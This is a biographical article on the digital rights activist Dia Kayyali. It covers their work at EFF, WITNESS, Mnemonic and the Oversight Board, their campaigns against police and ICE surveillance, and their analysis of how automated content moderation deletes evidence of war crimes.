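# Dia Kayyali: career and public work in digital rights and content moderation

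## Dia Kayyali's career and the organisations they worked for

Dia Kayyali, who uses the pronoun "they", is a Syrian-American lawyer, activist and consultant in digital rights, the field concerned with human rights such as privacy and free expression where people depend on digital technology to exercise them. Much of their work deals with content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up what users post. They have argued to technology companies, US and EU policymakers, and newspaper readers that automated moderation deletes evidence of war crimes. They first worked on a related subject, police and government surveillance, and returned to it in 2025.

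Dia Kayyali worked for three non-profit organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), WITNESS and Mnemonic, and then for the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions. Between and after these jobs, Kayyali worked as an independent consultant and held fellowships, most recently at Tech Policy Press in 2025. Their published biographies list job titles but almost never give years, so this chronology is based on a signed letter, a few interviews and some conference programmes that carry dates. None of these sources dates the Oversight Board job.

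### Education and early activism

Kayyali earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology, magna cum laude, from the University of California, Berkeley, and a law degree, cum laude, from the University of California's Hastings College of the Law. The author's note to Kayyali's *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media* (2022), an essay in the journal *Sociologica*, lists both honours but not the graduation years. Kayyali held a legal fellowship in 2012, which suggests that they had finished law school by about then.

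That fellowship was at the Bill of Rights Defense Committee, a US civil liberties group, where Kayyali helped grassroots groups to restrict national security policies that they considered too broad. From 2010 to 2015 Kayyali also sat on the board of the National Lawyers Guild, an association of left-leaning American lawyers and legal workers. *Dia Kayali* (the surname is misspelled), a short biography from Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, lists both positions and is unusual in giving dates.

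It is also the fullest account of why Kayyali went into this work. As a high-school student, they were teargassed at the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization. They say they first understood that day that people fighting for human rights need documentation. Their interest in surveillance came later, from living in the United States as a Syrian-American after the attacks of 11 September 2001. openDemocracy's author profile, *Dia Kayyali*, attributes this interest more specifically to the experience of Arab and Muslim Americans in those years.

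Each motive fits one half of Kayyali's career, perhaps because the biographies were written for different audiences. openDemocracy's profile and InfoconDB's *Dia Kayyali*, an entry in a database of hacker conferences, both date from just after the EFF job, which was largely about surveillance. Both mention only 9/11. The tear gas first appears in biographies written after Kayyali joined WITNESS, an organisation that teaches people to film abuses. The biographies differ in emphasis, which is no reason to doubt either story.

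### EFF and Coding Rights

EFF is a San Francisco non-profit whose attorneys, activists and technologists work on privacy, free speech and surveillance. Kayyali's job title there was "Activist". The earliest firm date for the job is 18 February 2014, when Kayyali signed EFF's *Domain Awareness Center, Phase 2 Contract Award*, a letter urging Oakland's city council to reject a citywide surveillance centre. They may well have started earlier.

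Kayyali coordinated national and local campaigns against surveillance, and made the case for privacy and anonymity to government bodies and companies. They also worked on two ongoing EFF projects: Street Level Surveillance, on the technology that police use, and Surveillance Self-Defense, a guide for people who want to protect themselves from spying.

Kayyali left EFF around the end of 2015. On 20 November that year, they gave an interview at the World Forum for Democracy in Strasbourg, which openDemocracy published as *Street surveillance and skyrocketing self-defence*. In it, Kayyali introduces themselves as an EFF activist, but the editors' introduction calls them a former one. Kayyali most likely left between the interview and its publication.

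They then went independent. Quartz's *Dia Kayyali*, an undated contributor's note, describes them as a human rights consultant and writer who was then a fellow with Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist organisation that researches and advocates on how technologies are developed and regulated. Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2016* lists Kayyali among that year's visiting fellows, next to the words "Privacy International Rapid Response". Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns against surveillance, seems to have arranged the placement, since the byline of Kayyali's *I went hunting surveillance equipment during the Olympic Games* reads "Coding Rights visiting fellow via Privacy International". During the fellowship, Kayyali carried a specially rigged phone around the venues of the Rio Olympics to look for signs of police and military surveillance.

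### WITNESS

Kayyali then joined WITNESS, which helps people use video and technology to document abuses and defend human rights. As its programme manager for "tech + advocacy", they dealt with technology companies and worked on tools and policies that would let human rights advocates film abuses and publish the footage safely and ethically. At WITNESS, Kayyali's main focus shifted from what governments collect about people to what platforms do with what people post, though they continued to give activists legal and digital security support.

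Kayyali was programme manager at WITNESS by about May 2018, when it publicised an interview with them in a series timed to coincide with the start of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In the interview, Kayyali focused on training, saying that people whom the media often portray inaccurately can "tell their own stories and create their own media" if they know how to use a camera. Kayyali started the job between the Rio fellowship and that interview, which were well over a year apart, and the biographies do not narrow down the date.

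The evidence for when Kayyali last held the job is firmer. In October 2019 they helped produce a video opinion piece for the *New York Times* about war footage that platforms had removed. National Public Radio later interviewed them as a WITNESS programme manager, and WJCT News carries the transcript. The Taipei Times (2020) quoted them under the same title on 24 June 2020.

In the radio interview, Kayyali said that WITNESS worked very closely with Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the Syrian war. The two organisations had already published a 2019 paper on extremist-content rules jointly with EFF, Kayyali's former employer. Kayyali, who was then at WITNESS, was one of the paper's five authors, along with Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and two others. Syrian Archive's parent organisation was Kayyali's next employer.

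### Mnemonic

That parent organisation is Mnemonic, in Germany. Kayyali's *Sociologica* essay traces its history to a Facebook page. In March 2011 Hadi al Khatib and a few friends noticed that Syrians were posting a great deal of video every day and that nobody was summarising it in English, so they began posting summaries. Al Khatib left Syria in 2013 and kept hearing from videographers who had lost phones full of pictures or whose accounts Facebook had suspended. He founded Syrian Archive in 2014 to save as much of this material as possible, as potential evidence and as a record of what people had lived through.

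Mnemonic began in 2017 as the umbrella organisation for this archive and others modelled on it: Yemeni Archive (2018), Sudanese Archive (2019) and Ukrainian Archive (2022). Its staff preserve and verify social media posts, train activists who want to build their own archives, and handle requests from courts and investigators for particular items. They make only a small part of the collection public. They take on archiving work only where they have local knowledge, and when choosing conflicts they give heavy weight to whether local people have asked for help.

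As associate director for advocacy at Mnemonic, Kayyali worked on the organisation's lobbying. They followed lawmakers' and technology companies' decisions about content moderation and argued about how those decisions affected people in practice. *Dia Kayyali* (2021), a contributor record that The Conversationalist created on 12 February 2021, gives their new title, so they had probably joined Mnemonic by then. The magazine could have edited the text later, so the date is good evidence but not proof. If it is right, Kayyali moved from WITNESS to Mnemonic in the eight months after June 2020.

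Kayyali left Mnemonic in the late summer or autumn of 2022. Their *Sociologica* essay, published on 17 October 2022, describes them as associate director, but they had submitted it in August, and the author's note may date from then. Bread&Net's *Dia Kayyali*, a biography published by the digital rights conference for a session on 17 November 2022, describes them as having served "most recently" at Mnemonic.

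Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025* gives Kayyali's title at Mnemonic as "Policy Director". Bread&Net still listed "Associate Director of Advocacy" after Kayyali had left, which leaves almost no time for a late promotion to explain the difference. Several sources from the period also use the older title, including re:publica's 2022 conference biography, *Dia Dia*. "Policy Director" looks like a loose description written two years later, so associate director is the title to use.

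The other outlier is Tech Policy Press' contributor page, *Dia Kayyali*, which in March 2026 still listed Kayyali as working at Mnemonic, although they had not returned there. Its text matches The Conversationalist's 2021 record almost word for word, as does the text in Eradicate Hate Global Summit's *Dia Kayyali*, from a 2022 conference. Hosts copied this stock biography without updating it, so it is evidence only about 2021. Tech Policy Press' own fellowship page lists Mnemonic as a past employer.

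Alongside these jobs, Kayyali held two advisory seats. While still at WITNESS, they were on the advisory board of OnlineCensorship.org, a project that collects users' reports of posts that platforms have taken down. They also held an advisory seat with the TRUE project at Swansea University, which the law professor Yvonne McDermott started to study how far people trust user-generated evidence, such as phone footage of an attack. Kayyali's biographies from the autumn of 2022 list the TRUE seat. Those from 2025 list neither seat, but they are too short for the omission to show that Kayyali had given them up.

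### The Oversight Board and the 2025 fellowship

Kayyali was a senior case and policy officer at the Oversight Board, a staff post rather than a seat on the Board. According to the Board's notes to editors, its decisions on whether a post stays up or comes down bind Meta by contract, but its wider policy recommendations do not. Officers can have a speciality too. Just Security's profile *Jenny Domino* describes Domino, another senior case and policy officer, as also the policy lead on elections and civic space. Kayyali's biographies give only the title, not the cases or policies Kayyali handled.

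There is equally little evidence for the dates. Bread&Net's biography of November 2022 doesn't mention the Oversight Board, and Kayyali had left the Board by 17 January 2025, so the job falls somewhere in those 26 months. At a 2024 conference on terrorism and social media, Kayyali co-chaired a panel with Andrew Smith of the Oversight Board. The programme, TASM's *Panels and Abstracts* (2024), lists Smith under the Board's name but Kayyali under that of the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a civil society body that advises governments and companies on terrorist content online. If both had worked at the Board at the time, one would expect them to be listed the same way. A stint in 2023 or early 2024 therefore fits best, though a few months late in 2024 would also fit, and speakers sometimes choose which of their affiliations to print.

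By January 2025 Kayyali was working as a technology and human rights consultant and community organiser. That month Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication about technology and democracy, named them one of nine reporting fellows in its second group. The fellows were to write about the governance of artificial intelligence, the regulation of social media, digital rights, and the places where state and corporate power meet. *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025) gives the number of applications as close to 700, while the fellowship page gives it as over 800. On either figure, roughly one applicant in eighty or ninety was accepted.

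The fellowship page lists six pieces by Kayyali. Three are about surveillance, including its use in US immigration enforcement. The others are a guide for advocates on automated moderation, an article on information gatekeeping, and a criticism of a decision by the Oversight Board, their former employer.

Kayyali's work since the fellowship is unclear. A later version of Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025*, online in August 2026, listed new positions for some of the other fellows, with Anika Collier Navaroli teaching at Columbia Journalism School and Eryk Salvaggio working as a researcher at Cambridge. Kayyali's entry was essentially unchanged from January 2025. Kayyali may have continued consulting or taken a new job that was not added to the page.

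## Surveillance: from local police tools to AI in immigration enforcement

Kayyali treats surveillance as a civil rights problem as well as a privacy problem. In their view, governments concentrate surveillance on groups they already distrust, and use what they learn to deport, prosecute or frighten people in those groups. Kayyali was making this argument at EFF, where their work, according to InfoconDB, focused on surveillance, national security policy and the overlap of criminal justice, racial justice and digital civil liberties. In the EFF blog post *The History of Surveillance and the Black Community*, they wrote that the federal government's long record of spying on African Americans in the name of "national security" mattered to the current debate about spying. In their 2025 articles, Kayyali applies much the same reasoning to immigrants and student protesters.

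### Police equipment and local votes

At EFF, Kayyali worked mostly on street-level surveillance, which EFF's *Meet Rayhunter* (2025) defines as the technology that authorities use to spy on people going about their everyday lives. Examples include number-plate readers, face recognition and cell-site simulators. EFF's Street Level Surveillance project explains how each technology works, who uses it and what limits EFF wants.

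One of Kayyali's local campaigns concerned cell-site simulators, often called IMSI catchers or Stingrays. EFF's *Cell-Site Simulators/ IMSI Catchers* explains how they work. A mobile phone normally connects to the nearby tower with the strongest signal. The simulator broadcasts a signal that is stronger, or appears to be, so phones in range disconnect from the real tower and connect to the device. It then makes each phone transmit its IMSI, a number unique to the SIM card, and locates the phone. Police can use the device to find a suspect's phone if they already know its number, or to collect every number in the area, in some cases from 10,000 phones at a time, and identify the owners later. If the device can also force a phone onto the old 2G standard, it may be able to intercept unencrypted calls and texts.

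In February 2015, Laurie Smith, the sheriff of Santa Clara County in California, asked for a cell-site simulator costing $502,889. According to Mountain View Voice's *Sheriff wins OK of cell phone tracker* (2015), she told the county's board of supervisors that it would help deputies find wanted criminals, suspects, and children and adults at risk. EFF's examples partly support her claim. Police in Baltimore used a simulator to track a kidnapper, but police in Annapolis used one to investigate the theft of $56 worth of sandwiches and chicken wings. The device also collects data from everyone else within range, and it can interrupt emergency calls.

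Santa Clara's supervisors approved the purchase four to one, on condition that two committees first hold hearings and develop a policy for using the device. The county dropped the plan that May because it could not agree on a contract with the manufacturer, Ozer (2015) reported for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *VICTORY! Santa Clara County Abandons Plans to Purchase a Stingray*.

Kayyali (2015) cited press coverage of that reversal in a letter to the supervisors of neighbouring Alameda County, whose sheriff, Greg Ahern, wanted to upgrade the simulator he already had. Kayyali asked the supervisors to refuse, and to make Ahern and the agencies he represented answer questions in public about how they used it. Within days the supervisors postponed their vote on the $113,000 upgrade. The Washington Times (2015) attributed the delay to complaints from local civil liberties advocates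 in general, so Kayyali's letter was one of several objections. The district attorney then released a draft policy on the device's use, and the ACLU of Northern California criticised it before the supervisors took the matter up again on 17 November.

Sheriff Ahern had already bought a drone without telling the public, despite earlier opposition. In another EFF post, which Gizmodo republished as *How Police Bought a Drone in Secret Despite Public Disapproval*, Kayyali recalled a packed hearing at which residents, EFF and the ACLU testified for more than three hours about his plan to obtain one.

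Santa Clara County passed an ordinance in June 2016 that was meant to prevent that. Before using any surveillance technology, county law enforcement agencies must report how they will use it, justify it and defend it at an open meeting. Palo Alto Online's *County cracks down on police surveillance technology* (2016) reported that the ordinance was hailed as the first of its kind in the country and that the supervisors passed it 5–0. EFF (2016) had written in support of it that February, after Kayyali had left. The ordinance required for every surveillance technology what Kayyali had requested in Alameda for a single device.

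### Canary Watch

Kayyali also helped create Canary Watch, a website about secret demands for user data. US authorities can send an internet company such a demand, for instance a national security letter, with a gag order that forbids the company to mention it. Companies can get around the gag with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that they have received no such demand. If one arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers who notice can guess why. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

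Help Net Security's *Canarywatch* names Kayyali as the author of Canary Watch's launch announcement, which sets out the legal theory behind canaries. The First Amendment to the US Constitution mostly prevents the government from forcing people to say things, so a company could argue that it can't be made to reissue a statement that has become false. EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech, but no court had ruled on canaries. A missing statement warns only people who are checking for it, so Canary Watch, which EFF ran with the Calyx Institute and groups at Harvard and New York University, listed the known canaries and tracked changes to them.

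The list grew from eleven canaries to almost seventy in about a year. The partners then closed the project, and EFF declared it a success that had run its course. It probably did succeed in publicizing the idea, but on EFF's own evidence it worked badly as a warning system. Companies updated their statements late, moved them to new addresses, or removed them and later put them back unchanged, which caused numerous false alarms. In one of the clearer cases, Pinterest had reported zero national security requests every quarter, then switched in 2015 to reporting "0-249" every six months, a format the law offers to companies that have received a request. Even then, EFF could say only that the change strongly implied Pinterest had received one.

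Even a correct signal from a warrant canary was not much use. When Reddit's canary disappeared in 2016, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that the company had received a national security letter. But he pointed out that such a letter can affect one user or millions, and he could think of nothing useful to do with the news (Schneier, 2016, *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*).

### Fieldwork at the Rio Olympics

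In 2016, Kayyali used a rigged phone to search the Olympic venues for cell-site simulators on behalf of Coding Rights, but it was hard to prove surveillance this way. According to EFF, phone apps that claim to detect these simulators may not be accurate, and nobody can detect a passive IMSI catcher, which listens without transmitting. A phone search can find signs of an active simulator, but a negative result would not have shown that the police had none. EFF was still working on the problem in 2025, when it released Rayhunter, a free detection tool that runs on a cheap mobile hotspot.

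### The three articles of 2025

On 8 March 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had been a graduate student at Columbia University until the previous December. His arrest was part of an apparent effort to deport students who had joined protests in support of Gaza. Days earlier, the news site Axios had reported on "catch and revoke", a State Department plan to use AI to help cancel the visas of students who appeared to support Hamas. The plan involved reviewing the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. A department spokesperson described this as vetting and told The Intercept (2025) that it would cover visa interviews and continue for as long as a student stayed in the country.

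Kayyali (2025), in *AI Surveillance on the Rise in US*, argued that the alarm over AI was misplaced because racism and xenophobia drive such surveillance programmes and the methods are old. As evidence, they traced the use of secret lists, informants and harassment against particular communities from the blacklists of suspected communists, through COINTELPRO, the FBI programme that spied on and disrupted activist groups, to the no-fly list and the infiltration of Muslim communities after 2001. They also cited a finding by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, had monitored social media since at least 2010 and expanded the practice for immigration vetting from 2014, under President Obama. Kayyali did consider the speed of the crackdown and the government's disregard for constitutional limits to be new.

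Most of this argument is sound. Before Trump returned to office, Parvini, Burke and Bedayn (2024) reported for the Associated Press that he would inherit surveillance and AI tools from the Biden administration. Kayyali also suggests that an inaccurate list like the no-fly list "could be responsible" for ICE's detention of several European and Canadian travellers, but offers no evidence that any list was involved.

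Kayyali's second article, *Ask the Experts*, came out on 22 April and asked specialists, including Harvard faculty associate Petra Molnar, how the administration was using AI in immigration enforcement. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ask the Experts* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Molnar says that technology "is ultimately about power". Kayyali then concludes that people with a US passport, and either the money for a lawyer or access to volunteer legal help, are able to resist. Molnar was more concerned with the data. She said in an interview for Borderless Magazine's *How Technology Could Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2025) that more data gives those who gather it more power and control, and feeds an economy that has grown up around its use.

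The third article, from June, was about biometrics, meaning physical characteristics such as faces, irises, voices and gait that can identify a person. A face recognition system can compare a traveller with one passport photo or search for a stranger among millions of stored faces. In *The High Stakes of Biometric Surveillance*, Kayyali (2025) discussed the spread of face scans at airport security and plans by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to expand its face recognition system. They also described uses abroad. Huawei had tested software in China to alert the authorities when a camera identified a Uyghur, Russia had tracked draft evaders and anti-war protesters, and Hungary had announced that it would use face recognition to enforce its ban on Pride events.

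The two experts in the article differ on how well the technology works. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digital images, says that face recognition is now very good, mainly because people have uploaded billions of photographs. Dave Maass of EFF, whom Kayyali cites from a *Wired* report, found in CBP's own test records that cameras aimed at cars often failed to get usable pictures of everyone inside. Kayyali argues that greater accuracy would not solve the problem. Better training data might reduce the errors that have led to false arrests of Black people, but a more accurate system is also more useful to a government that wants to find its opponents. This is the strongest argument in the three articles because it does not depend on which expert is right.

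### What AI has changed

Kayyali's claim of continuity can be tested against the tools ICE had by 2026. Agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches for it in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use throughout an operation in Minnesota that involved 4,000 arrests, by the city of Minneapolis's estimate. ELITE, an app from the data-analysis company Palantir, compiles a dossier on a person and calculates how likely they are to be in a given area, according to WVXU (2026). Older equipment is also still in use. Experts who spoke to Sahan Journal (2026) about the Minnesota operation listed Stingrays along with face recognition.

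Surveillance has changed most clearly in scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an analysis by the American Immigration Council, reported that ICE sends private contractors as many as 50,000 names each month, and that the contractors use AI and commercial databases to find the people. Identification on the street is also faster. A face scan can produce a name on the spot, whereas a Stingray yields a number that police must still connect to a person, and works only if the target is carrying their phone. Michigan Public's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) includes an interview with an observer who encountered immigration agents, and more than 30 people have described similar encounters under oath in an ACLU lawsuit in Minnesota. When the station asked DHS why agents were showing observers that they knew their names and where they lived, DHS did not answer and said it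 would not reveal its methods. The government's lawyers deny that agents have violated the Constitution.

Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) argues that the most serious long-term effect of AI surveillance will be to deter people from speaking and protesting. This harm can occur without any mistake or arrest. Kayyali's March article gives it too little weight. They grant that new technology makes surveillance faster and more extensive, but treat that as secondary. Yet the informants and investigators of earlier campaigns could follow only a limited number of people, and AI raises that limit.

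More scans also mean more mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the error rate at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, and says that accuracy is much lower in uncontrolled settings with uncooperative subjects. An ICE official told a conference that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 200,000 times, according to attendees who spoke to 404 Media. Even at one in 1,000, that would mean about 200 wrong results, and the error rate would probably be higher in an uncontrolled setting such as a Minneapolis street.

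AI's effect on costs is harder to determine. It probably lowers the cost of checking each additional person, but total spending has risen. El Semanario (2026) reported that DHS has spent $622.8 million on data analytics and $228.6 million on buying data since January 2021. ICE's annual budget rose from about $8 billion to about $28 billion in July 2025. In April 2025, ICE procured ImmigrationOS, a Palantir system for identifying, tracking and deporting people. Biometric Update's *US immigration crackdown spurs wave of digital resistance* puts the contract at $30 million, running through 2027. The article also cites Amnesty International as saying that ICE was already using the system for programmes like "catch and revoke", but Amnesty had said only that there was a high risk of such use.

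An ICE spokeswoman quoted in *How ICE Already Knows Who Minneapolis Protesters Are* defended the agency's tools by saying that police had used technological innovation to fight crime for years and that "ICE is no different". Kayyali would accept that history but draw the opposite conclusion. DHS also maintains that, because a person reviews the output, its AI tools are not high-risk, a label that would bring stricter disclosure. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a fallacy because the output influences the reviewer. That objection is most serious for an app like ELITE, whose score helps determine where agents go.

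In their March 2025 article, Kayyali called for street protests, especially by people with US passports, and for legal hotlines in every major city. They also suggested lawful ways to spoil the government's data, such as posting misleading information or wearing realistic masks of Elon Musk. In June they instead proposed refusing face scans at airports and passing local laws to restrict or ban the collection and sharing of biometric data. Refusal has since proved to be of limited use, because ICE believes people cannot decline a Mobile Fortify scan, according to a CBP document that 404 Media obtained.

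Local law also had more force in 2015, when the county was the buyer and its supervisors could vote the purchase down. They have no vote on what ICE buys. Kayyali acknowledged that local rules would not reach every federal use, but argued that they could limit the local data that federal agencies receive. Such limits matter because CBP agents have used the camera company Flock's number-plate readers, which can track cars across the country. For the federal tools themselves, Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, wants Congress to cut off ICE's surveillance budget and ban data brokers from amassing and selling personal data. Two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson, took evidence on ICE's technology on 15 July 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse*, 2026), but in a shadow hearing, an unofficial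 session with no power to compel witnesses.

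## Automated moderation and the loss of human rights evidence

Large platforms rely heavily on software to find and remove propaganda, such as footage of an atrocity posted by the killers. The same footage can be evidence when a witness posts it. At WITNESS and then at Mnemonic, Kayyali argued that this software was also deleting human rights documentation, meaning the video, images and testimony of abuses that people keep for the public, researchers or courts.

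Courts use such material as evidence. *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud et al., 2019), which Kayyali co-wrote, describes a Swedish trial over the killing of seven captured Syrian soldiers. Facebook and Twitter posts helped to show that only 41 hours had passed between the soldiers' capture and their execution. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on videos from social media. Julian Nicholls, a trial lawyer at the court, told The Intercept (2017) that he lay awake at the thought that a useful video might disappear before his side could identify or preserve it.

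### How the software decides

*An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) explains the two main techniques platforms use, for readers who have to argue with technology companies.

Hash matching finds copies of a file that someone has already judged. Software converts a banned video into a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint. The platform stores this hash and compares it with the hash of each new upload. If they match, the platform can block the upload before anyone sees it. Kayyali calls the conversion cryptographic, which is slightly imprecise. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so finding near-identical copies requires a hash that stays similar when the picture does. PhotoDNA uses this second type. Microsoft developed it with Hany Farid in 2009 to detect images of child sexual abuse. Kayyali later interviewed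 Farid about face recognition.

In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube applied hash matching to terrorist content with a shared database, which belongs to their Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Sharing helps small companies that couldn't build their own database, but it also spreads mistakes, because a video that one member wrongly adds can disappear from the others' sites too. A hash contains no information about who is posting or why, so a witness who reposts an Islamic State clip as evidence produces the same match as a supporter who reposts it in admiration.

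A classifier assesses posts that nobody has judged before. People first label a large set of examples as breaking a rule or not, and the model learns patterns that separate the two groups. It can then score any new post for how likely it is to break the rule. The platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it chooses, for example by removing them, sending them to a human reviewer or covering them with a warning screen.

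A classifier's decisions depend heavily on its training examples. Classifiers for terrorist content concentrated on organisations that the United States lists as terrorist, and those lists left out far-right groups. Kayyali infers that the training examples were disproportionately in Arabic, which would help to explain the removal of Syrian footage. The inference is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can check it without the training data.

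### What a threshold costs

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 videos to a hypothetical platform, and 1,000 of them break a rule. At a low threshold, a classifier catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. At a stricter threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Low threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking videos flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Rule-breaking videos missed | 100 | 400 |
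| Permitted videos wrongly flagged (false positives) | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | 98.99% | 99.86% |

At the low threshold, more than nine flags in ten are wrong because permitted videos outnumber the others by 999 to 1. The strict threshold flags 8,991 fewer permitted videos but misses 300 more that break the rule. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the videos show. Three hundred clips of a massacre could do a lot of harm, and one of the 8,991 could be the only record of a crime. A platform can also combine the thresholds, removing the 1,599 videos above the strict one and paying reviewers to watch the 9,291 in between, of which 300 break the rule.

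The accuracy row doesn't help in choosing between the two classifiers, because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.9%, higher than either. Kayyali therefore wants advocates to ask what a company means by "99% accurate". The figure could be accuracy, precision, or recall, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that a classifier catches (90% and 60% here).

Citing documents leaked from Facebook in 2020, Kayyali reports in the guide that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorism wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong. If it meant that 77% of non-violent Arabic content was deleted, Facebook would have been removing most of the harmless Arabic posts on its site.

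Kayyali wrote the guide after Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would keep using automated filters for illegal and "high-severity" violations, act on other violations only after users reported them, and require much higher confidence before removing anything. In the example, this change is a move from the left column to the right. Terrorist content is presumably high-severity, so Meta's filters would still scan for it, but the higher threshold should mean fewer wrongful removals.

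In the guide, Kayyali mainly asks advocates to make platforms explain in precise technical terms how they operate, including what they are trading off and which communities bear the mistakes. Kayyali wants regulators to go beyond transparency and push platforms to weigh wrongful removals against the harm that removal prevents. They do not want to abolish automation, and say that doing so on the biggest platforms would be a dangerous experiment. Yet they also write that those platforms are "not worth anyone's effort", and place their hopes in decentralised networks whose users would help write the rules and build the training data. This conclusion is odd for a guide to questioning big platforms, although a decentralised network that used a classifier would also have to choose a threshold.

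### What disappeared from YouTube

In June 2017 Google announced that it would use machine learning to detect extremist videos on YouTube. WITNESS's partners began reporting removals in July. In August, Kayyali and Althaibani described the loss of thousands of videos in a WITNESS blog post, *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube*. They refer to WITNESS as "we", so Kayyali had probably joined by then. The losses included the channel of the Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian monitoring group, which had more than 32,000 videos. The group regained access to its files, but the public still could not see them at the time of the post. About 900 Syria-related channels disappeared within a few days, according to *Erasing History*, the Benton Institute's summary of a Fast Company report.

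Google said that over 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the previous month came down before any person had flagged them. In the 2025 guide, Kayyali objects that this figure leaves out false positives.

*Caught in the Net* made the broader argument two years later. Facebook had deleted a group called "Independence for Chechnya!", although its own training manuals listed the Chechen Republic of Ichkeria as not violating the rules, and a spokesperson admitted the error. Kurdish activists alleged that Facebook kept removing posts that broke no rule. An Emirati journalist had a satirical picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah under a rainbow flag removed. These examples illustrate bad moderation, but Al Jaloud and colleagues do not show that a machine made any of the three decisions. They blame the removal of the Nasrallah picture on human moderators, who were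 instructed to remove most images of terrorist leaders.

Their evidence on Syria is a count by Syrian Archive, which found that at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations had become unavailable on YouTube by May 2019, including 381 of air strikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. Syrian Archive gets such figures by comparing the copies on its own servers with what is still online at the original addresses. The method is simple and hard to dispute, but it cannot show why a video is gone. In a 2022 white paper for GIFCT, Kayyali acknowledges that only some platforms give enough information to establish why a post was removed. The total may therefore include videos that broke YouTube's rules and videos that their owners took down. The count also starts in 2011, six years before the new classifier.

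WITNESS was less careful in a January 2019 letter to the European Parliament, which blamed machine learning for "hundreds of thousands of false positives". Its evidence was that hundreds of thousands of videos had gone missing, which does not show how many were removed by mistake.

Restored videos are stronger evidence because YouTube itself put them back. By 2021, Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, according to TRT World's *Activists accuse YouTube of destroying digital evidence of Syria war*. Even so, the offline share of its YouTube collection rose from 13% in April 2019 to almost a quarter in 2021. Kayyali called this "a steady and ongoing bleeding-out". YouTube replied that it quickly reinstates videos when someone points out a mistake, and acknowledged that it was removing more permitted material because the pandemic had made it rely more on software.

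Losses also differ between wars. In October and November 2020, 53,846 tweets in Yemeni Archive's collection became unavailable, compared with a few thousand in a normal month. The Trump administration had indicated that it would designate the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, as a terrorist organisation. Twitter attributed the removals to its spam policy. Kayyali found the timing suspicious, and it is, but timing alone cannot show why the tweets were removed. In Ukraine, Mnemonic and the investigators at Bellingcat saw platforms remove less content than in Syria. Kayyali says this is because few of the combatants were on terrorist lists, the posts were not in Arabic, and the public and governments sympathised with Ukrainians.

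### What an archive can save

Because platforms remove videos quickly, Syrian Archive's staff copy a video to servers outside the platform before verifying it, then back it up on servers in other parts of the world. Mnemonic gives each item a unique digital ID, according to Rights CoLab, and SBS's *Saving history* describes how it archives material with a hash. This hash has the opposite purpose to the one in GIFCT's database. It should change if anyone alters the file, so an archivist can show a court that the video is the same one they saved years earlier.

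The hash cannot show that the original video was authentic. To check that, investigators examine any surviving metadata, such as the time of recording, and geolocate the video by matching landmarks in it to a real place. A street sign is often more useful for this than footage of the violence. Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power* describes how Mnemonic's staff focus on such details, with the sound off where possible, to limit the trauma of the work.

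Material from Syrian Archive contributed to the 2019 prosecution of three Belgian firms that had shipped Syria a chemical used to make sarin.

But an archive can save only what it finds, and it cannot see data that only the platform holds, such as the internet address from which someone posted. In the Swedish case, prosecutors had to go to Facebook to verify the metadata. An archive also cannot always get a channel restored. In 2017, YouTube's software erased the page of Al Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen journalist, three years after Islamic State murdered him for his reporting. Without him, nobody could get the page restored.

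In the GIFCT paper, Kayyali opposes having platforms keep everything they remove to preserve evidence. The reasons come from Kayyali's work on surveillance. Most people who appear in war footage are not suspects, many are in danger, and governments could demand whatever a company stores. In 2017, Egyptian authorities stepped up arrests of LGBTQ people after pictures of concertgoers with a rainbow flag circulated online.

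Kayyali instead wants a narrow legal route for the ICC and UN investigators to request removed posts. The ICC largely cannot use the treaties through which states obtain evidence from each other, and the US Stored Communications Act restricts what companies may disclose. Kayyali doubts that the Act covers public posts and thinks companies are mainly worried about liability. Kayyali surveyed companies about how they apply the law and how long they keep data, but only one replied.

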